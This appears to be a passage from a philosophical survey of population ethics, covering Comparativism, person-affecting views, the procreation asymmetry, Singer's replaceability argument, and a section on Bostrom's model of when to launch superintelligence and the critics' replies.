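Even then, the view would give no weight to the fact that the child already exists. Suppose the couple will have a second baby whatever they do, and can give 80 years to one child and 41 to the other. Most people would presumably give the longer life to the existing child, because then nobody is worse off than they could have been. The critical-level view ranks the two options equally, since both have a value of 121 − 2k. It would also favour extension in the pure case even if the two worlds had no inhabitants in common, because it favours concentrating welfare in as few lives as possible.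 Existing people benefit only when they happen to be the ones who receive that welfare.

This preference for fewer, longer lives holds however long the lives are. The view ranks lives of a thousand years above twice as many lives of five hundred, although Broome himself is unsure whether giving a 100-year-old another century is better than giving that century to someone new. If the lives are bad, the same arithmetic implies that it is better for half as many people to bear all the suffering. Arrhenius also reports the philosopher Krister Bykvist's point that our reaction to the couple probably reflects parents' special duties to their child, which would make it poor evidence about which outcome is better.

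### Counting comparative harm

Arrhenius thinks many people are moved by a simpler idea, that we shouldn't make anyone worse off when nobody else benefits. *Comparativism* tries to build this idea into the value of outcomes. It uses the *Principle of Comparative Harm*, which says that a person suffers comparative harm in an outcome if she would have had more welfare in an available alternative where she also exists. In this technical sense, even someone with an excellent life is harmed if her life could have been slightly better. The value of an outcome depends on its total welfare and its total comparative harm.

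In the pure case, replacement deprives each of the first five billion people of a century of good life. Extension harms nobody, because the people who would have come later never exist. Total welfare is equal, so the harm to the first five billion makes replacement worse. Comparativism still counts new people's welfare in full, unlike theories that count only the welfare of people who will exist anyway.

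Some philosophers think people do lose something by never existing. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Note on Pummer's "Worseness of nonexistence"* describes Theron Pummer's argument that failing to create people can be as bad as cutting an existing life short. If he is right, the five billion people never created under extension lose a century each, just as the first five billion do under replacement, so Comparativism no longer favours either world.

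### Objections that Comparativism can survive

Arrhenius first shows that a simple version of the theory ranks some outcomes in a cycle. The example has three outcomes, each containing two of the same three people. In the first, Xavier has a welfare of 10 and Yasmin has 5. In the second, Yasmin has 10 and Zoe has 5. In the third, Zoe has 10 and Xavier has 5. If we compare two outcomes at a time, the second ranks above the first because it is better for Yasmin, the third ranks above the second because it is better for Zoe, and the first ranks above the third because it is better for Xavier. Comparativists can avoid this cycle by considering all three options together. Each outcome then has a total welfare of 15 and one person who is 5 units worse off than they could have been, so all three are equally good.

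This solution makes the value of an outcome depend on which other outcomes are available. If we add a fourth outcome in which Xavier lives alone with a welfare of 15, the third outcome becomes worse than the second, although nothing within either has changed. Arrhenius thinks comparativists can reply that an outcome's identity depends partly on the available alternatives. We may never know all our options, but that is a problem for every theory on which we ought to choose the best one.

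More surprisingly, an outcome can rank below one in which everybody has lower welfare. Suppose Maya could have a welfare of 10 or 6, and the only other option is for Noor to exist instead with a welfare of 5. If each unit of harm cancels a unit of welfare, Maya's life at 6 has a value of 6 − 4 = 2, so Noor's life at 5 ranks higher. Comparativists may accept this as a consequence of caring about harm. It is harder to accept if Maya's better life was never a realistic prospect, perhaps because trying for it would fail nine times in ten and Noor would exist instead. Arrhenius suggests measuring harm by expected welfare. Trying for Maya's best life gives her an expected welfare of only 1, so a guaranteed 6 would not harm her.

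### The dilemma about weight

Arrhenius finds a case about energy policy more troubling. A policy would lengthen the lives of present people, but its waste would shorten the lives of people born later, who would not exist without it. Without the policy, different people would be born later, and everyone would live equally long. Suppose the policy gives present people 100 good years and later people 80, while everyone gets 90 without it. The totals are equal, and equality seems to favour rejecting the policy. But comparativism favours the policy because present people would each lose ten years without it, while the later people could not have lived longer than they do. It would still favour the policy if the later people had only 75 years. He thinks this is an odd result for supporters of long life, since it can mean choosing fewer total years, shared less equally.

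Comparativism can also fail to protect existing people. Suppose ten people can each have a welfare of 10, for a total value of 100. Alternatively, they can have very short lives with a welfare of 1 each, alongside 200 new people who also have 1 each. Total welfare in the second outcome is 210. The original ten have each lost 9 units, so we subtract 90, which leaves a value of 120. Comparativism therefore ranks the second outcome higher, even though the ten people who exist in both outcomes lose nine-tenths of their welfare.

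Giving harm more weight raises the number of newcomers needed to make the larger population better, but for any finite weight, some number is enough. If we subtract *h* for each of *n* existing people whose welfare falls from *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u*<sub>2</sub>, the larger population is better once the number of newcomers exceeds n(u<sub>1</sub> − u<sub>2</sub> + h)/u<sub>2</sub>. In the example, this is 10 × (9 + 9)/1 = 180.

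Comparativists could give harm absolute priority, so that no amount of new welfare could outweigh even the smallest harm. Arrhenius imagines that rejecting the energy policy would give one existing person a single pinprick on her fifth birthday, while adopting it would mean that a vast number of future people had lives barely worth living instead of excellent ones. If harm had absolute priority, adopting the policy would be better. A large weight on harm therefore produces absurd results in cases like this, while a small one gives existing people little protection, and Arrhenius sees no acceptable solution. He had reached a similar verdict in *The Person Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, where he argued that the versions of the theory are either counterintuitive or compatible with utilitarianism.

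Lewis grants that Comparativism gives some reason to extend lives, but adds another objection. Suppose Adam can either live alone with a welfare of 10 or have 11 in a world with three new people, one with 10 and two with 1 each. If we can choose which of the three gets the best life, each of them could have had 10. Any world with all four people contains 23 units of welfare, but two of the newcomers are each 9 units worse off than they could have been, and subtracting these shortfalls leaves 5. The world where Adam lives alone scores 10 − 1 = 9, because he could have had 11. Comparativism therefore ranks it higher, even though the four-person world is better for Adam and everyone in it has a good life. If only two of the newcomers could have had the best life, the four-person world would have scored 14 and ranked higher.

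### Whose complaints count most?

Otsuka (2017) later defended the idea behind Comparativism in *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off*. He argues that a person's complaint about being worse off than she could have been is weighty if she will exist whatever we choose. If her existence depends on our choice, her complaint counts for much less and almost never outweighs the overall goodness of the outcome.

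Otsuka discusses a choice much like the couple's. Beth will certainly exist. Either she lives to 70, or she dies at 50 and a second child, Ann, lives to 71. Otsuka thinks we should give Beth the longer life because Ann has no claim to exist, even though this means 70 years of life in total instead of 121. To check that we are not just objecting to a larger population, he adds a third possible child, Cathy, who will live to 50 if Beth lives to 70. Each option now contains two children, one of whom dies at 50. Otsuka still favours Beth's longer life, though it means 120 years in total instead of 121.

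This distinction resolves Lewis's case. The newcomers' complaints are weak because one option leaves them all out, so those complaints don't require us to choose Adam's solitary life. Noor's life at 5 no longer ranks above Maya's at 6 either, since Maya's existence also depends on the choice. Otsuka explains the difference by saying that a complaint is weaker when a reasonable alternative would have been even worse for the person making it. For example, people who get moderate noise from a new airport have a weaker complaint if an equally good site was next to their homes.

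Otsuka says only that an existing person's complaint can often override the overall goodness of an outcome, not exactly how much it weighs, so Arrhenius's dilemma remains. His proposal is also about what we ought to choose, so someone could accept it and still agree with the total view about which outcome is better. Harney's *The Dual Force of Welfare* (2027) develops a "dual theory" for comparing outcomes, with separate chapters on choices between two outcomes and among several.

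Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, proves that a whole family of theories faces trouble once there are three options. These theories always permit an option that harms nobody, at least when the only considerations are who exists and how well off they are. The proof uses a case like this one, where the group of other people is very large:

| | Ella | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
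| Option 1 | −9 | do not exist |
| Option 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option 3 | −10 | 1,000 |

Option 1 seems wrong because it leaves only a miserable life when everyone could have had a good one. Option 2 leaves an enormous number of people each 999 units worse off than they could have been. If only Options 1 and 3 were available, Option 1 would harm nobody, so these theories would permit it. It would be bizarre if adding Option 2 required us to choose Option 3, which is even worse for Ella. These theories therefore imply either one of these unattractive results or that every option is wrong.

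Campbell thinks the least bad response is to allow unlimited harm to the others, though he still considers that a serious drawback. Otsuka's proposal covers only lives that are not bad overall, so it doesn't settle what to do about Ella. The proof doesn't refute comparativism, because comparativism doesn't imply that harmless options are permissible. If Options 1 and 3 are the only choices, comparativism favours reducing Ella's welfare slightly to create the many happy people.

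### Replacing a whole population

Both of Arrhenius's theories rank leaving the ten islanders alone, with 40 more units of welfare each, above replacing them with ten newcomers who would have 41 each. Replacement would add 10 units of welfare in total but also ten extra lives, so the critical-level theory ranks it as worse if the critical level is above 1. If a unit of harm counts as much as a unit of welfare, Comparativism gives replacement a value of 410 − 400 = 10 and leaving the islanders alone a value of 400.

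That protection disappears if the newcomers are much happier or more numerous. If each of the ten newcomers could expect 100 units, the critical level would have to be above 60 to save the islanders. With no limit on the number of newcomers, it would have to be at least as high as a newcomer's lifetime welfare. If the newcomers would have wonderful lives, a level that high might protect existing people from being replaced. But it would also imply that every ordinary human life makes the world worse, so it would be bad for existing people to have children.

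Comparativism would rank replacement higher once there were twenty newcomers with 41 units each, since 820 − 400 is 420. The imbalance is far greater for humanity as a whole. Suppose that sparing ten billion people meant giving up the 10<sup>30</sup> future lives implied by Bostrom's more cautious estimate, and that each new life contained as much welfare as each victim would lose. For sparing the existing people to rank higher, avoiding harm would have to matter about 10<sup>20</sup> times as much as creating welfare, and a weight that large would again produce the absurd results about pinpricks.

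Neither theory treats killing as worse than failing to extend a life. An islander who loses 40 units suffers the same comparative harm whether someone murders her or nobody invents the medicine that would have saved her. Otsuka notes in a footnote that a person we kill has still existed, so her complaint keeps its full weight. He also thinks that, barring unusual circumstances, we should not even consider options that involve killing her. Most people would agree, but his theory of complaints does not explain why killing should be ruled out when letting someone die for the sake of new lives may not be.

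## What follows if only people who will exist anyway count?

Under comparativism, enough happy newcomers can outweigh what existing people lose. A narrow person-affecting view counts only people who will exist whatever we choose, so it leaves the newcomers out. If someone killed and replaced the ten islanders, each islander would lose 40 units, so replacement would score −400 compared with leaving them alone. The score would be the same with ten newcomers, a trillion or none.

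### Nobody is worse off for never existing

In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) answers critics who think utilitarianism obliges us to have as many happy children as possible. He reads the classical utilitarians as saying that everyone should be as happy as possible. In his view, this means only that if a person exists, they should be as happy as possible, which doesn't require anyone to create more people.

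Narveson thinks that, leaving aside effects on other people, the happiness a child would have gives a couple no moral reason to have it. The child would not be happier than before, because there was no earlier time at which the child was less happy, so, in his view, nobody gains. He compares the opposite view to a trick played by the king of Fervia, an imaginary country. The king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians will soon rise, and he plans to achieve this by annexing a city of blissful Martians. The annexation raises the average without making any Fervian happier.

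The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart said he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings. Narveson calls this a matter of taste. In his view, people may like big populations but have no duty to create them.

The philosopher Ingmar Persson thinks that people who never exist miss out. He argues that nothing is good or bad for them, and that this is worse for them than a life that is good overall. Bykvist and Campbell, in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, reply that one thing can be better for someone than another only if both have some value for that person, just as one object can be heavier than another only if both have weight. A neutral life has a value of zero for whoever lives it, much as water can have a temperature of zero degrees. But never existing has no value for anybody, so on their view it can't be worse for someone than a good life.

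According to *Utilitarianism and Interests*, existence can be good for someone without being *better* for them than never existing, so creating people may still do them good. Supporters of the narrow view therefore have to explain why we have reason to give good things to existing people but no reason to give anyone a good life by creating them.

If only people who will exist anyway count, as the narrow view holds, Shiller's case for replacement fails early. He asks humanity to make way for happier successors, but if we never build them, nobody will have lost anything. This objection holds only while the successors' existence depends on us. Suppose ten strangers are certain to reach an island where ten people live, and there is only enough food to keep ten people alive. Each stranger could expect 41 more units of welfare, and each islander 40. The strangers will exist anyway, so their welfare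 counts on the narrow view, and the comparison is 410 to 400, just as it is on the total view. The narrow view excludes the claims of merely possible people, but it contains no rule against killing the islanders to save the strangers.

### Misery, pollution and what comes after us

Suppose an engineer could build a conscious program that would suffer terribly for a thousand years. The program would exist only if she built it, so on the narrow view its suffering gives her no reason not to build it. Once it was running, it would exist whatever she did next, so she would have a strong reason to relieve its pain. It is absurd that she would have a reason to stop the suffering a second after it starts but no reason to avoid starting it.

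She might count everyone who ever actually exists, so that the program's suffering would count if she built it. But then what she ought to do depends on what she does. Suppose she has to build one of two programs, and the first would suffer for 25 years and the second for 50. Whichever she builds, only that program's suffering counts, so she should have built the other. She acts wrongly either way, even though 25 years of agony is plainly less bad than 50.

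The narrow view also gives Clare no reason to wait two months for a healthier child. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* describes a similar but larger choice, about a carbon policy that would be slightly worse for each of the eight billion people now alive. The trillions of people living two centuries from now and later would be far better off, but like any large policy, it would also change who those people are. If only people who will exist anyway count, the policy should be rejected because it is slightly worse for the eight billion. In a later essay, Narveson says that Parfit's questions about such cases led him to return to the subject.

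Narveson ended his 1967 paper by asking whether a universe with people is morally better in itself than one without them, and he thought it was not. After everyone now alive has died at a normal age, Earth could belong to human descendants, happy machines, miserable machines or nobody. On the narrow view, all four outcomes are equally good unless the difference affects existing people. The view therefore gives us no reason to make way for happy successors or to avoid leaving the planet to miserable ones.

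### The procreation asymmetry

Hardly anyone accepts that last result, and Narveson didn't either. He thought that a couple who know their child would be miserable have a duty not to have it. Many philosophers agree with him that a future person's misery is a reason not to create them, but that a future person's happiness is no reason to create them. Together these claims make up the *procreation asymmetry*. Some writers state it in terms of outcomes instead of reasons, saying that adding a bad life makes the world worse but adding a good life doesn't make it better.

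Narveson defends the asymmetry by looking at how people break duties. If we have a duty to relieve suffering, we break it only when someone is suffering and we fail to help them. A couple who have a child with a painful, incurable disease create a person whose suffering they will fail to relieve, but declining to have a happy child leaves no one less happy than they could have been, because the child doesn't exist.

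But if a child's future misery can count against having it, why can't its future happiness count in favour? One could simply stipulate the difference. The philosopher Ben Bradley has discussed, without endorsing, a theory that counts everyone's suffering but counts happiness only for people who will exist anyway. This theory implies that the engineer who builds the tormented program acts wrongly. But it doesn't imply that Clare should wait for the child with the longer life, since each child's existence depends on her choice.

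### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, tries to explain the asymmetry without mishandling cases like Clare's. He thinks that well-being matters because people matter, and that philosophers have gone wrong by treating it as something to promote, so that more of it is always an improvement, whoever has it. On his account, a person matters because of facts about her, for example that things can go well or badly for her and that she can choose her own ends. No such facts hold of someone who never exists, so there is nobody for whose sake we could regret the happiness she would have had.

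Narveson had already remarked that a duty to keep our promises doesn't oblige us to make as many as we can. Frick develops the comparison. If you promise to walk a neighbour's dog tomorrow, you have a reason to walk it. Being able to keep the promise is no reason to make it, but knowing you will be away is a reason not to make it. Practical needs can work the same way. You need a working oxygen mask to climb Everest, so not having one is a reason to stay at home, but having one is no reason to go.

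He argues that creating a person also brings into force a standard that her life should go well. If we can't meet that standard, we have a reason not to create her. If we can, creating her isn't wrong, but we have no reason to take on the standard. Engineers who could build only miserable minds should therefore build none, while those who could build blissful minds don't have to build any.

To handle Clare's case, he needs a different kind of conditional reason, one on which she should have the child whose life will go better if she is going to have a child at all. A standard that ruled out only bad lives wouldn't help her choose, because both of her possible children would have lives worth living. He needs a standard that ranks good lives against one another without giving anyone a reason to create one.

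A reason like this may be awkward for opponents of replacement. If there will be a next generation anyway, and an artificial one would have better lives than a human one, it seems to favour the artificial one. It would not justify killing anyone, or adding successors to a world that could do without them. But Shiller wants artificial children to replace biological ones, and the asymmetry alone doesn't rule that out.

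Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones but argue that it relies on a further asymmetry it doesn't explain. Failing to meet a standard counts against an outcome, but meeting it doesn't count in the outcome's favour, which is very close to what Frick set out to explain. *Against conditional beneficence* objects that conditional reasons are only reasons to avoid bad outcomes, and never reasons to want good lives.

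The comparison with promises seems weakest here. Keeping a promise usually means only that nobody has grounds for complaint. A happy life seems to be more than an absence of complaints, and most people who have one are glad of it. Frick can answer that these people matter now that they exist, so their gladness matters too. This may satisfy those who already find the asymmetry plausible, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks happy lives are worth creating.

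### Does the asymmetry favour extinction?

The asymmetry can seem to support letting humanity die out. Nils Holtug imagines people who would be equally happy whether they carried on the human race or had no children. Among the billions who might live later, a few would surely be miserable. If misery counts against creating people but happiness doesn't count in favor of it, extinction seems better.

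Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, replies that this assumes a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad overall. He argues that anyone who accepts the asymmetry about outcomes already has good reason to reject that assumption.

When supporters of the asymmetry call adding a good life "neutral", they should mean that the world with the extra life is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without it. Suppose "neutral" meant "exactly as good". Then adding Ben with a welfare of 5 and adding him with a welfare of 6 would both be exactly as good as not adding him, and so exactly as good as each other. But adding him with a welfare of 6 is better for Ben and worse for nobody.

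Now suppose that Ada exists and Ben might. As before, Ω means that a person doesn't exist.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ada alone | 5 | Ω |
| Unequal pair | 5 | 1 |
| Equal pair | 4 | 4 |

The equal pair is better than the unequal pair, because the same two people share a larger total equally. The unequal pair isn't worse than Ada alone, since it only adds a life worth living, so the equal pair isn't worse than Ada alone. Yet Ada has one unit less welfare in the equal pair than she has alone, and the only other change is supposed to be neutral. Broome calls such neutrality "greedy", because adding a neutral life can cancel out something bad. He takes this as a reason to reject neutrality, but many of his critics accept that neutrality is greedy.

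Greedy neutrality can also keep misery from making an outcome worse. Suppose Ada, whose welfare is 5, could live with two people at 1 each, or with the same two people at −1 and 5. The second arrangement is plausibly better, because one companion gains 4 units and the other loses only 2. Ada living alone isn't better than the first arrangement, so it isn't better than the second either, despite the bad life in it. A future with some miserable people therefore need not be worse than extinction.

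But Mogensen also shows that the same neutrality can cancel out benefits. Suppose that Ben's arrival raises Ada's welfare from 5 to 6, while Ben has a welfare of 1. This is worse than both of them having 5, which is no better than Ada having 5 alone. So Ben's arrival doesn't make things better, although Ada gains and Ben's life is worth living. Similarly, someone who accepts the asymmetry may be unable to say that human survival would be better than extinction, even if every future life were good and survival had other advantages.

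This greed is a problem for the ten islanders too. Suppose each of them has already had 40 units of welfare and can expect 40 more. Adding eleven newcomers with lifetime welfare of 1 each would not make things worse, and the total would be 811. An outcome where all twenty-one people had 40 units each would be better than that, because they would be equal and the total would be 840. This would happen if someone killed the islanders today and created eleven newcomers with 40 units each. By the same reasoning as in Ada's case, the outcome of this massacre is not worse than leaving the islanders alone.

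The narrow view avoids this result because it gives no weight to the newcomers. A version of the asymmetry that concerns only our reasons, like the one Frick defends, might avoid it too. But anyone who applies the asymmetry to outcomes needs some other explanation of what is wrong with the massacre.

### Do most people share the asymmetry?

Many philosophers find the asymmetry intuitive, but it is less clear that other people do. In an experiment by the economist Dean Spears, almost three in four participants said that a new person's happiness is in itself a reason to create them. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that confounding factors make the study invalid, and warns that people can come to accept the asymmetry by misreading their own intuitions. People could easily misread them if they picture delighted parents along with a happy child,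 and Narveson agreed that a child's effects on others can be a reason to have it.

In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus, Mogensen and colleagues describe experiments in which participants judged imaginary populations and the addition of new people. On average, participants thought it good to create a happy person and bad to create an unhappy one, so they did not treat happy additions as neutral. They gave suffering more weight than happiness, and thought happy people had to outnumber unhappy ones for the happiness to make up for the suffering. They also cared about both total and average happiness, and gave more weight to the total when the researchers encouraged them to reflect.

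These results suggest that common sense supports a milder asymmetry, in which happiness counts for something but suffering counts for more. This view would still favour creating happy successors if nobody had to make way for them. Surveys can't show whether common sense is right, but philosophers who defend the full asymmetry can't assume that most people agree with them.

### Betting everyone's life on superintelligence

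In a 2003 essay, Bostrom advised total utilitarians to put safety far ahead of speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that people who care only about those already alive might have more reason to hurry AI development, even though their own lives are at stake. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. He compares superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

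In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, if it goes well, cures ageing and keeps everyone's annual risk of death near that of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 0.07%. That gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If launching it also has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The chance of survival, 1 − *x*, therefore must be more than 40/1,400, or about 2.9%. So launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

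A more general version also allows for changes in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub>m<sub>1</sub>)/(q<sub>1</sub>m<sub>0</sub>)

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> measure how good a year of life is before and after. With death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the limit is 97% if life is no better afterwards and almost 99% if it is twice as good. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

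Bostrom then considers the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk that launching it kills everyone is 50% today and falls each year by 5% of the previous year's level. Waiting lowers this risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. Under his formula, the best time to launch is just under nine years from now, when the risk is still 32%. People alive today would then live about 774 more years on average, compared with 700 if the launch happened at once.

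The very high limits depend on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. In one of his models, people discount future years at 3% a year. If life is no better after launch, that rate lowers the limit from 97% to about 44% in the simple choice between launching now and never launching. He also considers people who value extra years less the more they already have. Such people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, as most of us would.

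These changes usually lengthen the best delay without making it very long. In his models, the best plan is often to move quickly until superintelligence is technically possible, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Healthy young people can wait, but old and sick people have the most to gain from haste. If ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing dramatically, waiting decades could make sense for everyone.

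If a superintelligence killed everyone and then flourished for a billion years, its flourishing would have zero value in the model, just as if it had left the planet empty. The narrow view therefore gives us no reason to sacrifice ourselves for our successors. However, it can favour risking every human life, and everything that might come after us, for our own sake.

Bostrom treats this view as one of a few ways of looking at the problem, without claiming that it is right all things considered. He leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

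### Objections to the bet

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks these disclaimers are too convenient, because they let Bostrom publish an argument for rushing ahead and then deny that he recommends it. Häggström adds that scholars are responsible for what they choose to study first, especially if a disaster might prevent the promised follow-up from appearing. This is a fair worry about how politicians and AI companies might use Bostrom's paper, but it doesn't show a mistake in the calculation.

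Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk, though he doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. The omission stands out given the comparison with surgery, because a surgeon who thinks an operation would increase a patient's life expectancy still has to ask the patient. In reply to a similar complaint, Bostrom has said that one can analyse the trade-offs to inform a choice without settling who should make it. That is reasonable, but AI companies could launch a superintelligence without asking any of the people it would put at risk.

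In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. One reader pointed out that the simple model would then justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average person would get 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40. About 7.8 billion of the eight billion people alive would be killed. The reader added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think Bostrom's gamble is worse than this killing, because 240 million survivors could rebuild, whereas the gamble would probably leave nobody.

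Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years, though his later models include some of this. He also suggested that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. He noted that a lottery with 3% winners would produce very unequal lives, which some people think is bad even when everyone had the same chance.

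The first reply is correct, so nobody should quote the 97% figure as a recommendation. The second may help a government that merely declines to ban AI, but it offers much less help to a company that switches on a machine it expects to kill everyone. The third is right that the lottery is more unequal, but the gamble avoids inequality only because it will probably kill everyone, which would be a strange reason to prefer it.

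Other critics note that failure might be worse than death, for example if whoever controlled the AI kept everyone else in permanent servitude. In the simple model, failure has a value of zero. If failure instead meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after success would be good, the highest risk acceptable to someone who cares only about her own future would fall from 97% to about 49%.

Many critics also say that, besides long and pleasant lives, existing people want their children to do well and the world to go on after them. Häggström doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He accepts that someone could say people are confused about what they really want, but he thinks acting on that would be a bad kind of paternalism when it could kill everyone.

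Bostrom discusses people's concern for their families but thinks it roughly cancels out. A grandmother may favour delay for her grandchildren's sake, while they may favour haste for hers. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive, so it leaves out her wish to have great-grandchildren and her wish that people will still be around to read books and play football in 2400.

Bostrom agreed with readers that people have such wishes, but said that a wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction. One critic argued that governments care about later generations too, and that practically any politician would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if everyone now alive could expect a happy life. Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view still describes governments better than neutrality between all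 possible people, since governments spend far more on their current citizens than on the distant future and often leave later generations with large debts. That shows that governments give later generations less weight than current citizens, but they may still give them some.

Someone who holds the narrow view can still count these wishes, because the people who have them already exist. If getting what we want is part of what makes our lives go well, extinction can be bad for a woman who wants humanity to continue, even if future people don't count. How much risk she should accept then depends on how strongly she wants humanity to continue. If she would rather die at eighty in a world that carries on than take a 97% chance of ending it, her own interests give her a reason to oppose the launch.

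## Why might a person be irreplaceable?

People's desires about the future may also affect whether someone else could replace them. In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) uses these desires to explain why people are irreplaceable and some animals are not. Unlike supporters of the narrow view, he allows that a newcomer's good life has value. In *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2025) argues that Singer's explanation fails, and that a moral constraint on killing must provide much of the explanation instead.

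### Receptacles and desires

In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that the pig "has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", since without that demand there would be no pigs. Singer calls this the replaceability argument. On the total view, killing an animal is no loss if an equally happy one takes its place, as when the farmer breeds a second contented pig. It is as if animals were jars of something precious, and breaking one didn't matter if the contents were poured into another without spilling. Singer warns against taking the image too seriously, because pleasure can't exist apart from someone who feels it.

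He points out that the argument applies well beyond farming. If any happy life can replace another, we might have to remove nearly all human beings to make room for a much larger number of small happy animals. The argument must also apply to human beings with minds like those of the animals. Singer imagines parents who have a clone of their child made as a source of organs, engineered so that its mind never develops beyond infancy. The clone has a pleasant life until someone painlessly kills it, and like the pig, it would never have existed without the demand for its body.

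Singer thinks that whether a being is replaceable depends on whether it can see itself as existing over time. Some animals may be conscious but have no wishes about next week. If someone killed such an animal in its sleep and created a similar one, this would be no different, from the animal's point of view, from falling asleep and waking up. So in his view, the birth of another such animal can make up for its death. Persons, who are self-conscious and to some degree rational, want to finish their studies, have children or just stay alive, so Singer thinks death inflicts a loss on them "for which the birth of another is insufficient compensation".

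The philosopher Lori Gruen objected that the line between persons and other animals is blurred. A cow on her way to greener grass has a desire that she can satisfy only by staying alive. Singer agreed, in a reply on the National Humanities Center's *Comments on: Taking Life* (2011), that this desire is a reason not to kill her, though killing her would be less seriously wrong than killing a being with a clearer and longer view of its own future.

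### Hart's objection and the moral ledger

Singer was then a preference utilitarian, who thought we should satisfy desires as far as possible. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted that this theory protects persons any better than a theory about pleasure does. If a person's desires, even the desire to live, can be outweighed by other people's, he asked, "why cannot they be outweighed by new preferences created to take their place?" Suppose someone kills an islander who wants to live another forty years and creates a newcomer who also wants forty years and gets them. If we only add up satisfied desires, the newcomer seems to make up for the islander's loss.

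Singer replies that it is good to satisfy a desire someone already has, but that creating a desire in order to satisfy it has no value in itself. Nobody makes themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water in the house. People do take a walk before a good dinner to work up an appetite, but only because they already want to enjoy the meal. He suggests that we think of each new desire as a debit in a moral ledger, and of satisfying the desire as merely cancelling that debit. If the islander's desire to live has a strength of 40, killing her leaves a debit of 40. A newcomer with a desire of strength 41 adds a debit of 41, and satisfying the desire only cancels that debit, so nothing is left over to offset the islander's loss.

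This *debit view* would also explain the procreation asymmetry. Parents who have a miserable child create debits that nobody can cancel, while a happy child's debits disappear, so there is no reason to create a happy child. The view even implies that Clare should wait if the child with the shorter life would leave more desires unsatisfied.

But nobody satisfies every desire. Singer admits that, on this view, even the best life would leave a small debit, so it would have been better if none of us had been born. To avoid this conclusion, he compares a universe with no sentient life to one in which several billion people have rich lives full of love, work and discovery, but die with some desires unsatisfied. The second seems obviously better to him. He concludes that some things have value whatever anyone prefers, though he concedes that a preference utilitarian could insist that the two universes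 are equally good. His own view then contains two kinds of value, and he has no clear way to weigh them when they conflict.

Replacement would set the love and knowledge in the successors' lives against existing people's desire to live. The philosopher Leslie Francis objected that a large enough credit must be able to outweigh a debit, and Singer agreed. He had meant only that a new life no better than the old one doesn't make up for a killing. He granted that his argument does not rule out killing one being to replace it with another whose life is much better. This concession matters little when the argument is about raising pigs for meat, but it matters more when the argument is about replacing humanity, because people who want to do that promise much better lives.

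The ledger gives us even less protection from successors who already exist. R. G. Frey asked what a preference utilitarian should say if millions of people intensely wanted someone dead. Singer answered that every desire counts at the most basic level, even a sadist's, but that we do better with laws and attitudes that ignore sadistic desires. But successors could want our land without being sadists, and a trillion of them would have many desires to weigh against ours.

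### McMahan's case against the ledger

McMahan thinks the ledger suits only some desires. The philosopher Bernard Williams called a desire *conditional* when satisfying it matters only if you will still be alive. You want water tomorrow because you expect to be alive, so that desire gives you no reason to survive the night. A *categorical* desire, such as wanting to finish a novel or see your daughter grow up, does give you a reason to stay alive. Satisfying a conditional desire usually just prevents discomfort, though McMahan notes from experience that a drink can be intensely pleasurable if you are dehydrated enough.

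People are born without categorical desires and acquire them only as they mature. If each new desire put us in a bad state and satisfying it merely got us out again, then on a theory in which only desires matter, lives could be bad or neutral but never good. We also keep satisfying our old desires and need new ones to strive for. McMahan cites Bertrand Russell, who thought that rich people who can satisfy every whim without effort lose an essential ingredient of happiness. If gaining and satisfying a new desire is good for someone who already exists, McMahan argues, it should also be good in the life of someone we create, and Hart's objection then applies again.

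Singer's other values don't solve the problem. He needs love and knowledge to outweigh a child's unsatisfied desires, since otherwise it would be wrong to have even a very happy child. But if they can do that, enough love and knowledge in newcomers' lives can outweigh the islander's desire to live. Singer could give desires absolute priority, so that no amount of other value could outweigh a frustrated desire. That would save the islander, but it would also make having children wrong, because every child will have some desires that nobody can satisfy. Singer brought in the other values to avoid this conclusion, known as antinatalism.

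He might avoid this by holding that the good things in a life can compensate only for frustrations in that same life. A child's friendships could then compensate for her own disappointments but not for the islander's death. This fits how most people think about compensation, but it means not adding up value across different people, and a utilitarian can't easily give that up.

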